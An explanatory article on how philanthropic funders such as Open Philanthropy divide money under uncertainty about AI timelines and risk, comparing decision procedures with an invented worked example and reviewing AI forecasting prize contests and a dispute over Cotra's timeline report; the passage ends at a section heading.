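# How philanthropic funders decide under uncertainty about AI: acting on one worldview or weighing several

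## Worldviews, timelines and decision procedures in philanthropy

Some philanthropic funders try to do as much good as they can with their money, whatever the cause. They therefore have to compare projects with very different aims, such as providing bed nets against malaria, improving conditions for farmed hens, and researching how to keep advanced AI under human control. The comparison depends on when, if ever, AI will transform the world, how likely that is to end in catastrophe, and how much animals, or people who will live centuries from now, count relative to people alive today. Nobody can settle these questions at present, and holding the money back until someone can is also a decision about how to use it.

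In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, about facts, values or both, that favours a certain kind of giving. A decision procedure is the rule a funder uses to turn its beliefs and values into an allocation of money. Two funders with the same beliefs and values can make quite different grants if they follow different procedures.

Holden Karnofsky wrote that essay for Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker he co-founded. Most of the evidence on how such choices work in practice comes from this organisation. It grew out of GiveWell Labs, an initiative inside the charity evaluator GiveWell (Berger, 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). GiveWell (2017) says it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook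 and Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, and over Karnofsky's years there its grantmaking rose from single-digit millions of dollars to many hundreds of millions a year. In November 2025 it was renamed Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over 4 billion dollars. The money has gone to malaria vaccines, housing policy, farm animal welfare and, since 2015, AI safety.

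### Disagreement about facts

A credence is the probability that a person or organisation gives to a claim. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the year transformative AI arrives, including distant years and the possibility that it never does. Risk level here means someone's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

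Estimates of when transformative AI will arrive differ widely, partly because people are answering different questions. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its latest round, from December 2024, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. In the 2016 round, the date was 2061. But when the latest survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, and AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected a majority of the panel to agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming this happens before 2100. There is some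 reason to think the later dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters most of all. This is weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive than it looks, because a forecaster can underestimate progress over 18 months and still be right about 2050.

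Estimates of the risk vary at least as much. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites an earlier forecasting tournament's estimate of about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for a broader outcome that includes a permanent and severe loss of human power. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he sees about a 50% chance of everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI.

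People usually reduce a timeline to its median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, and so lose most of the information a funder needs. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) illustrates this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a leading proponent of short timelines. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord converts this distribution into US presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A funder that relies on the median and plans only for the next term has chosen the most likely term, but has a 65% chance of being unprepared.

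The probability of early arrival matters most for grants that pay off only if AI comes soon. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2038, but one gives a 2% chance of arrival before 2030 and the other gives 25%. An emergency project that is useful only before 2030 is worth over twelve times as much on the second forecast as on the first. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, and he gives about a 20% chance of arrival within the next five years. That is high enough to justify a good deal of emergency preparation, but low enough that a project that takes five years to produce results, such as a book, keeps about 80% of the value it would have had if AI were no concern.

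### Disagreement about values

Some uncertainty is purely factual. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the example of someone deciding whether to pack waterproofs, who knows how much she minds getting wet but not whether it will rain. A funder unsure whether transformative AI will come in 2030 or 2045 is in a similar position, provided it knows what it wants to protect.

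A funder often does not know how much weight to give one cause's benefits relative to another's. Karnofsky compared bed nets with campaigns that press companies to stop caging hens. GiveWell then estimated that its top charity saved a year of human life for about 100 dollars. Open Philanthropy estimated that a dollar spent on corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at one cent each. For someone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. For someone who values the human year 100 times as highly, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good, and for someone who thinks hens do not suffer in any way that matters morally, they do none. Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the true exchange rate between hen-years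 and human years would fall in the narrow band where the two causes do about equal good per dollar, so more accurate cost estimates would hardly help.

Future generations raise the same difficulty, which bears directly on AI. On some views, nearly all the value of preventing extinction comes from saving the people alive now. On others, that is a tiny part of the value, because everyone who would have lived later also counts. A funder and its critics can therefore agree on the timeline and the level of risk but still disagree sharply about how much an AI grant is worth.

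Actual worldviews mix the two kinds of disagreement. A view on hen welfare, for example, depends on whether hens feel pain, which is largely a question of fact, and on how much their pain matters, which is a moral question. Karnofsky added disagreement about method. Some people trust a calculation whose inputs are mostly guesses, while others prefer to back projects with measurable results.

### Three decision procedures

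An option $a$ can be a single grant or a way of dividing the whole budget. The value $v_i(a)$ is the good that $a$ does if worldview $i$ is right, and $p_i$ is the funder's credence in worldview $i$. The worldviews are mutually exclusive, and the credences add up to 1.

Conditioning on one worldview means funding whatever would be best if that worldview were certainly true. The funder settles on a worldview $k$ and picks the $a$ that maximises

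$$v_k(a).$$

The formula does not specify how the funder chooses $k$. The funder may choose the worldview it finds most probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses this approach for moral theories as "My Favorite Theory". Alternatively, the funder may choose the worldview in which it thinks money does the most good.

Expected-value weighting keeps every worldview in play. The funder scores each option in every worldview, multiplies each score by its credence in that worldview, and adds up. It picks the $a$ that maximises

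$$\sum_i p_i\,v_i(a).$$

Budget splitting assigns each worldview $i$ a share $s_i$ of the money, which goes to whatever $v_i$ ranks highest. It produces no overall score. One natural rule for setting the shares is $s_i = p_i$, so that a funder with 30% credence in a moral theory spends 30% of its money as that theory recommends. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this rule Proportionality and write that Moskovitz and Tuna promised to give away billions in apparent accordance with it. The word "apparent" is an important qualification, because Karnofsky's 2016 account of worldview diversification, Open Philanthropy's policy of supporting the best giving opportunities of several worldviews, did not fix the shares.

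Weighting possibilities by their probability can select an option that is best under none of them, as a medical example shows. A doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the partial cure a value of 90, the full cure 100 and death −100. With even odds, B and C each have an expected value of 0 and A has 90, so she should prescribe A. If she instead conditioned on B being the cure, she would choose B, and if she conditioned on C being the cure, she would choose C. She would not choose A in either case. Similarly, a funder that conditions on one timeline will pass over a grant that does fairly well on every timeline but is best on none. So will a funder that splits its budget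 between timelines, at least until the best grants on each timeline can use no more money.

Conditioning on the most probable worldview has another weakness, because which worldview is most probable depends on how one divides the possibilities. On Kokotajlo's numbers, the next presidential term is more likely than any other term, at 35%. If one divides the same forecast into "this term" and "any later time", then "any later time" is more likely, at 72%.

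Kaczmarek and colleagues object that expected-value weighting tends to send all of a donor's money to one cause. They imagine a donor with 60% credence in a moral theory on which a dollar for deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory that reverses the ratio. A dollar for deworming then scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and a dollar for soup kitchens scores 2.6. The donor therefore gives the whole fortune to deworming, whereas Proportionality would split it 60 to 40.

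The example assumes that the millionth dollar does as much good as the first, but many causes have diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar does less good than the one before. Karnofsky roughly guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, past a certain point, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. When returns diminish like this, a funder using expected-value weighting also spreads its money across causes until the last dollar does the same expected good in each, though the resulting shares can be very different from the funder's credences.

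### The need for a common unit

The sum in expected-value weighting makes sense only if all the $v_i$ are in the same unit. This is rarely a problem for factual worldviews, because a life saved is the same kind of thing whether AI comes in 2030 or 2045. Moral worldviews may have no common unit. Multiplying all of one moral worldview's scores by 1,000 leaves its ranking of the options unchanged, and its adherents would have no reason to object, but it may change which grant has the highest weighted sum. Conditioning and budget splitting with fixed shares avoid this problem because they only compare options within a worldview.

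Some moral theories only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, so they give no number to compare with a count of lives saved. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can calculate an expected value across moral theories. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends expected-value weighting, but only for moral views whose scores one can measure and compare, and leaves the remaining views to some other rule. Karnofsky did not know which group Open Philanthropy's worldviews belonged to. He thought they might be incommensurate, meaning that there is no meaningful way to compare the good done according to one with the good done according to another.

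A funder could reasonably use different procedures at different levels. It might use expected value to weigh timelines within its AI budget, where the goal is the same, and still split its overall budget between AI and animal welfare.

### Leverage

Leverage is how much difference a dollar makes in a given possible world. It is separate from how probable that world is, and expected-value weighting multiplies the two. Take a funder choosing between projects that help only in scenario A and projects that help only in scenario B. The next dollar should go to A whenever

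$$\frac{v_A}{v_B} > \frac{p_B}{p_A}.$$

If a funder gives scenario A a 10% probability and scenario B 90%, preparing for A is the better bet only if a dollar does more than nine times as much good in A as in B. That can be the case if, for instance, hardly anyone else is preparing for A. The funder may then spend most of its money preparing for A even though it thinks A probably won't occur, much as a household buys fire insurance. Karnofsky gave an extreme example in which one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the others, so even a 1% chance that it is right makes it the best bet.

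Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares the leverage people have over AI if it arrives early or late. The usual argument for focusing on early arrival is that few people are preparing for it and the risk of AI taking over is higher, so there is more risk to remove. Taylor and MacAskill reply that later arrival gives a funder time to grow its resources and understand the problem better. They also argue that avoiding a takeover is worth more in some worlds than in others, because a surviving civilisation can still go badly, for example if a handful of people seize power. They estimate that the future after an avoided takeover is worth 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill) if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. They conclude that experienced researchers who can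 start now should concentrate on the early scenarios, but that funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years. They hold this conclusion tentatively, writing that if they had redone the estimates on another day, the results could easily have favoured the early scenario.

Expected AI timelines change what gets funded. Detailed plans built on existing safety techniques are worth most if AI comes soon. Outreach to students, support for early-career politicians, and building an AI safety community in China all take years to produce results. Ord favors a balanced portfolio, but he agreed in an interview with Robert Wiblin that work on short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected.

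It is hard to infer a funder's beliefs from its grants. Suppose that 80% of a funder's AI money goes to projects that help only if transformative AI arrives before 2030. Under proportional budget splitting, the funder's credence in early arrival is 80%. Under expected-value weighting, it might be 15%, with the larger share of money explained by how much more the funder expects its grants to achieve if AI arrives early. If the funder is conditioning on early arrival, the grants are almost no evidence of how likely it thinks early arrival is.

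## One budget divided by three procedures: a worked example

Suppose a funder has 100 units of money for work on AI and will spend all of it now, so the example ignores how to spread spending over the years. The funder is unsure only about when transformative AI will arrive. All the numbers in this example are invented and round enough to check by hand.

The funder gives a credence of 0.20 to AI arriving within 10 years (the early world), 0.25 to it arriving in 10 to 30 years (the middle world) and 0.55 to it arriving after more than 30 years, if ever (the late world). It can fund urgent technical and policy work, which is worth most if AI comes soon, or it can fund researcher training or slow basic research, which take longer to produce results. The table shows how much good a unit of money does in each world, with the expected value in the last column.

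| Good done per unit of money | Early world (0.20) | Middle world (0.25) | Late world (0.55) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent technical and policy work | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Training researchers | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Slow basic research | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |

### Constant returns

We first assume that the hundredth unit does as much good as the first. A funder that plans only for the world it considers most likely, the late one, puts all 100 units into basic research, the best option in that world. The funder's median estimate of the arrival date is also more than 30 years away, so planning around the median would lead to the same grants.

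Expected-value weighting puts all 100 units into urgent work, because its expected value, 0.20 × 10 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.55 × 1 = 3.3, is higher than that of either other option. This result is uncomfortable because the funder thinks there is a 55% chance that AI comes late, in which case urgent work is the least useful option. But if AI comes early, which the funder thinks has a 20% chance, urgent work does ten times as much good as either alternative.

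Splitting the budget by credence gives 20 units to urgent work, 25 to training and 55 to basic research. The expected totals are 330 for weighting, 292 for splitting and 270 for conditioning on the late world. Weighting has to come first because it maximises the expected total, so the useful result is the size of the gaps. Conditioning does 18% less expected good than weighting, and splitting does about 12% less.

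Conditioning gives a different answer if the funder picks its world differently. If it picks the early world, where its money has the most leverage, the whole budget goes to urgent work, as it does under weighting. If it divides the late world into three periods, with credences of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, the middle world becomes the most likely and the whole budget goes to training.

Weighting is also fragile, because urgent work leads training by only 0.2 per unit. Training wins if urgent work's payoff in the early world drops from 10 to below 9, or if the credence in early arrival falls below about 18.2% and the credence in the late world rises by the same amount. Two funders who otherwise agree, one with a credence of 20% in early arrival and the other with 18%, would therefore have no grants in common.

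The disagreement between those two funders makes little difference to expected value. At 18%, urgent work scores 3.12 and training 3.14, so picking the wrong one loses less than 1%. Rankings that flip easily usually do so because the options are nearly tied. With the middle credence held at 0.25, basic research never has the highest expected value, and it ties with training, at 3.5 each, only when the credence in early arrival is zero. A small correction to the funder's credences therefore wouldn't justify choosing basic research, as a funder who conditions on the late world does.

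### Diminishing returns

Now suppose that the good done by each kind of work grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so that four times the money does twice the good. If $x_a$ is the money spent on option $a$, and $c_a$ is the option's expected value from the last column of the table, the expected total is

$$\sum_a c_a\sqrt{x_a}.$$

The total is highest when the last unit given to each option does the same expected good, $c_a/(2\sqrt{x_a})$, so each option's share is proportional to $c_a^2$. The squares are 10.89, 9.61 and 7.29, which gives about 39 units to urgent work, 35 to training and 26 to basic research. A funder that conditions on one world does the same calculation with that world's column instead of the expected values.

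| Plan | Urgent / training / basic | Good done, early world | Good done, middle world | Good done, late world | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value weighting | 39 / 35 / 26 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 44.4 | 52.7 |
| Splitting by credence | 20 / 25 / 55 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 50.3 |
| Conditioning on the late world | 4 / 35 / 62 | 25.5 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 45.9 |
| Conditioning on the early world | 99 / 1 / 0 | 100.5 | 34.8 | 12.9 | 35.9 |

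(The shares in the third row add to 101 because of rounding.)

The case for weighting is clearest in the columns for the early and late worlds. The plan conditioned on the late world does only about 37% as much good as the weighted plan if AI comes early, while the weighted plan still does about 87% as much good as the late-world plan if AI comes late. The weighted plan gives up 6.6 units of good in the late world, which has a probability of 0.55, to gain 43 in the early world, which has a probability of 0.20, so its expected gain is larger than its expected loss.

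Conditioning on the high-leverage world matched weighting exactly under constant returns, but with diminishing returns it does very badly. It has the lowest expected total of the four because it puts nearly all the money into urgent work, including the last and least useful opportunities there. A funder can therefore be right that its money goes furthest if AI arrives early and still be wrong to spend everything on that scenario.

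Splitting by credence loses under 5% of the expected total and has the best worst case of the four plans, at 49.1 units of good. A funder that cared a great deal about avoiding a very bad outcome could reasonably prefer it. However, the rule isn't designed to protect against bad outcomes, and other numbers could produce a split with a poor worst case.

The split also does slightly worse than it needs to, because each share goes entirely to the best option in one world, even as returns fall. If each share were divided in the proportions that would be best for the full 100 in its world, the combined portfolio would be about 28, 36 and 36. Its expected total would be 52.2, within 1% of the total from weighting. Allowing trades between the budgets might close more of the gap.

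Diminishing returns also make the weighted plan much less sensitive to the assumed payoffs. If urgent work's early payoff were 8 instead of 10, its share would fall from 39 to 33, whereas under constant returns it would fall from 100 to 0. The square root is a fairly mild assumption. It implies that ten times the money does about 3.2 times as much good, while Karnofsky guesses about twice as much. His guess would make the weighted plan slightly more even, at 38, 34 and 28.

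### The value of finding out

So far the funder has had to act on its present credences. If it could learn for certain which world it was in before spending, it would buy urgent work in the early world, training in the middle world and basic research in the late one. Under constant returns, the expected value per unit would be

$$0.20 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 5 + 0.55 \times 4 = 5.45,$$

up from 3.3. The funder could spend as much as 39 of its 100 units on the answer and still come out ahead, because the remaining 61 would do as much expected good as 100 did before. Under square-root returns a diversified portfolio already does tolerably well in every world, so there is less to gain. The expected total rises from 52.7 to 63.6, and the most the funder should pay is about 31 units.

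The funder could get about three quarters of the gain from knowing everything by learning only whether AI will arrive within 10 years. The money would go to urgent work if it will and to training, the best bet at 3.625 per unit, if it won't, for an expected value of 4.9. The forum post *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* reaches a similar view about AI governance, where the choice of actions seemed to depend only on whether AGI would come before or after about 2030. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any job a person can.) The post asks for similar thresholds for the risk level but identifies none. Its example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who raised his estimate of catastrophe from about 5% to over 10% without any clear change in what he recommended.

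The invented example suggests a reason for this. If the risk doubles in every world, every number in the table doubles, so the ranking of AI projects stays the same but their comparison with work on malaria or farm animals changes. A better timeline estimate is therefore more useful to a funder dividing an existing AI budget, while a better risk estimate is more useful to one deciding how large that budget should be.

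### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered to pay for both kinds of information. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, by Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), set out three credences and offered 500,000 dollars for any new analysis that moved one of them far enough.

| Claim | Credence | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
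|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, loss of control of it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The prize rose to 1.5 million dollars for moving either of the first two credences below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead described the credences as his own fair betting odds. They did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or the donors. Smaller prizes would go to the best reference work and the best critique on each question. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term predictions, could recommend further awards if they thought the Fund had wrongly rejected an entry.

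The Fund saw three ways it might be mistaken: AI might be a "misguided sideshow", AI might deserve even more of the money, or the Fund might be working on the wrong aspects of AI. Beckstead and colleagues strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and wrote that finding out would change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They did not say which grants they would add or drop at each threshold, so outsiders could not check whether the thresholds were set correctly.

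In a comment under the announcement, the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected to paying only for large changes and argued that the Fund should pay in proportion to how far an entry moved its credences. Otherwise, he argued, two entries that together crossed a threshold might earn nothing, or only the second might be paid. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Greaves's co-author on bargaining, replied that a shift a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to the funder as the full shift.

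He reasons that a funder with even credence in short and long timelines, and equally good opportunities in each, splits its money equally. If its credence in short timelines rises to 51%, it moves 1% of its money, and that money does only slightly more good than before. If its credence rises to 60%, it moves ten times as much money, and each dollar moved gains about ten times as much. The value of information therefore grows roughly with the square of the change in credence.

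Cotton-Barratt assumed logarithmic returns, where each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Under this assumption, splitting the budget in proportion to credence maximises expected value in his two-world case, so proportional budget splitting and expected-value weighting lead to the same grants. The grants differ when the returns curve is different, when leverage differs between worlds, or when a project helps in more than one world, and all three are true of the invented example.

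Michael Dickens, another commenter, made a more damaging criticism when he pointed out that the large prizes covered only credences about dates and danger. An argument that AI safety work was ten times harder than the Fund believed would affect the case for funding it about as much as lowering the risk estimate from 15% to 1.5%, and Dickens thought it would be easier to make than an argument for the lower risk. The worked example supports him, because a 10% fall in a single payoff is enough to change the best option, and the payoffs are at least as much guesswork as the credences. Beckstead answered that the prize was an experiment and he had wanted to start with something the Fund could communicate and judge cleanly.

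The experiment never finished because FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's team resigned in November, before the December deadline. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid, and suggested that entrants submit their work to Open Philanthropy instead.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy launched its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023, partly to encourage people who had started work for the Future Fund to publish it. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked entrants for the probability of AGI by 2043, or for the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. It offered six prizes totaling $225,000. A panel of its own staff judged the entries, giving two thirds of the weight to how much an essay changed a judge's beliefs and one third to how well it clarified the concepts.

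This design met some of the objections to the earlier prize. An essay could win without moving anyone's central estimate, for instance by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution or by showing which further research would be worth doing. Rewarding a change in shape is sensible because, in the worked example, moving credence from the late world to the early one can change what the funder should buy even if the median stays beyond 30 years.

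The contest's terms gave the panelists' own credences, which ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe. The first range matches the Future Fund's two payout thresholds for AGI, and the second is wider than its thresholds for catastrophe. Colleagues at Open Philanthropy, with access to the same research, therefore differed by as much as the Future Fund had thought would significantly alter its approach. A single timeline for Open Philanthropy in 2023 would average over that disagreement.

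The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winners, most of which argued that AI was less dangerous or further away than the funder's published work suggested. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one first prize for an essay arguing that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outpace its training in safe behaviour. The judges did not endorse every conclusion, and Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

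A third prize went to Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which bears directly on how a funder should use a risk estimate. Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but argued that such averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. On his model, the true risk is more likely than not below 3%, but a minority of possible worlds are much more dangerous. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* credits the essay with unusually concrete advice for funders: prepare separate strategies for a high-risk and a low-risk world, and spend more on finding out which one we are in. This advice fits well with expected-value weighting, but counts against the cruder habit of planning for a world of average danger, which may be unlikely.

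Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters estimated existential risks and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million for the Institute's later research.

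The contest does not seem to have changed many minds. When asked how much Open Philanthropy's views had changed, Schukraft replied that he would not read the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the staff who judged them. He added that the funder had no single view on these questions, and that a contest for the best challenges to its worldview was likely to pick sceptical winners.

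The money may still have been well spent, despite this disappointing result. The two sets of prizes came to 300,000 dollars, or 0.3 units out of 100 for a funder giving 100 million dollars to AI work. On the invented constant-returns numbers, the prizes would be worth their cost if they had even a 1 in 200 chance of revealing which world was real. The required chance would be higher once we count staff time and allow for the fact that no essay could reveal the answer for certain, but it would still be low.

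There is better reason to doubt that a funder can buy this kind of information at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a study in which people worried about AI and sceptics looked together for questions, resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved much toward the other during the study. The groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and they expected one of the best questions they found to narrow that gap by about 1 point. If the value of information grows with the square of the change, closing a twentieth of the gap is worth roughly a four-hundredth as much as closing all of it. A funder in this position should probably put more effort into choosing a portfolio that holds up under both views than into settling which is right.

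### Correlated payoffs, harm and unreliable credences

The example treats each payoff as a known number, but in practice payoffs are uncertain and tend to be correlated. Suppose urgent work's payoff of 10 in the early world is instead an even chance of 20 or 0, depending on whether current safety techniques work on very capable AI. The expected value is still 3.3, so a funder using expected-value weighting makes the same grants. But spreading the money over fifty urgent projects gives the funder little protection, because the projects would mostly succeed or fail together.

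Testing the techniques first also becomes worthwhile. If they work, urgent work is worth 5.3 per unit in expectation, and if they don't, the funder switches to training at 3.1. Knowing the answer in advance would raise the expected value from 3.3 to 4.2, even if the funder learned nothing about when AI will arrive. The projects' payoffs can also depend on one another. For example, basic research needs trained researchers, so cutting the training budget might also lower the return on research. A table with fixed payoffs cannot represent this dependence.

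The table contains no negative payoffs, but philanthropic projects can do harm. Suppose urgent policy work is harmful if AI turns out to be far away, perhaps because early warnings that look foolish make governments ignore later ones. If its payoff in the late world falls from 1 to −1, its expected value falls from 3.3 to 2.2, the lowest of the three. Under constant returns, expected-value weighting then moves the money to training. Budget splitting still puts 20 units into urgent work, because the early world's share goes to the project with the highest payoff in that world, regardless of its effects elsewhere. A funder that splits its budget therefore needs a further rule, such as a veto, for projects that one worldview supports and another considers harmful.

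Finally, the credences may not deserve much trust. Open Philanthropy had asked outside experts to review a report on AI timelines by its researcher Tom Davidson, whose estimate was one of Beckstead's inputs. In a comment on the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist collected the reviewers' doubts. In their joint review, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Strasser suggested that the evidence might not justify any precise probability. Another reviewer, Halpern, was uncomfortable representing this uncertainty with a single probability measure. Davidson replied that these complaints about precision did not imply that his estimate was too high or too low.

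Davidson's reply is fair about the estimate, but imprecision can still change a decision. Suppose the funder will commit only to a credence in early arrival between 10% and 30%, with the middle credence still at 25%. At 10%, training is best, scoring 3.3 to urgent work's 2.4. At 30%, urgent work is best, scoring 4.2 to training's 2.9. If the funder averages over the range to get 20%, it again funds urgent work. If it instead picks the option with the best worst case, it funds training, which never scores below 2.9. The choice between these two rules determines where the entire budget goes, and better evidence about AI may not settle it, because the choice is partly about how to act when the evidence is poor.

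## The dispute over which beliefs governed Open Philanthropy's AI funding before ChatGPT

Outsiders can read a funder's published forecasts but can rarely tell whether those forecasts guide its grants. In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky started a public argument over which beliefs had driven Open Philanthropy's AI grants before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Open Philanthropy has funded, and is one of the best-known proponents of the view that AI smarter than people will kill everyone.

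Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, of holding two bad beliefs. These were a median of about 30 years until AGI and a risk of "utter AI ruin" below 10%. He thought the organisation had reached both by invalid reasoning, let them control its funding, and promoted them at the expense of saner views. He had been saying this in private and wanted to give insiders a chance to refute it before he wrote it up.

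### The evidence Yudkowsky asked for

He would have changed his mind if he had seen evidence from before ChatGPT that views with shorter timelines or higher risk had governed substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had publicly put its reputation behind such views. He didn't care whether staff could argue for shorter timelines at work, whether dissenters gave invited talks, or whether mid-level employees wrote dissenting forum posts, because an organisation can tolerate any amount of discussion without letting it affect funding. He also gave no credit for public statements conceding, say, a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

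The cut-off date follows from his theory of where the beliefs came from. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had arrived at opinions that balanced the looks it would get from people it cared about. On his theory, ChatGPT changed which opinions drew contemptuous looks, so a short AI timeline adopted afterwards is no evidence of good judgement.

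His own evidence was two reports by Open Philanthropy staff and his recollection of staff telling him in person that the reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises. He gave no names or dates, and described himself as an outsider who hadn't engaged much with the organisation.

### Cotra's timeline report

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on AI timelines in September 2020. Her model compares the computation needed to train a transformative model, which falls as methods improve, with the largest training run anyone would pay for, which grows as chips get cheaper and budgets rise. In her model, transformative AI becomes feasible in the year the two meet.

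Nobody knew how much computation would be enough, so Cotra used six guesses based on biology, which she called "biological anchors". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* quotes her median requirement for each anchor, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and how fast she expected the requirement to halve. The table's last column adds the weight she gave each anchor in her report.

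| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Years to halve | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 3.5 | 5% |
| Brain-like network, short tasks | $10^{31}$ | 3 | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $3\times10^{33}$ | 3 | 10% |
| Brain-like network, medium tasks | $3\times10^{34}$ | 2 | 30% |
| Brain-like network, long tasks | $10^{38}$ | 2 | 15% |
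| Computation in all animal brains over evolution | $10^{41}$ | 2 | 10% |

The length of a task is roughly how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. The other 10% of the weight covers the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, so the distribution over dates is very wide. The cumulative probability reached 10% in about 2032, 15% in 2036, 50% in about 2050, 60% in about 2064 and nearly 80% by 2100. In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* revised these figures to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her median was about 18 years away when ChatGPT came out, well short of the 30 years in Yudkowsky's accusation.

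Cotra also set a demanding standard for transformative AI. The forecaster Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, pointed out that she meant software that could speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. Barnett still considers a median around 2050 reasonable for that event. AGI in the looser sense could arrive well before growth on that scale.

Yudkowsky thinks the method is worthless. He argued that if the same model can produce either 2030 or 2050, people must be starting from an intuition and then looking for parameters that fit it. Daniel Kokotajlo had got a median of about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet by changing each parameter to a value he thought more accurate. He replied that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions rather than the reverse. Either way, Open Philanthropy could have accepted Cotra's model without accepting her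 median.

### Carlsmith's risk report

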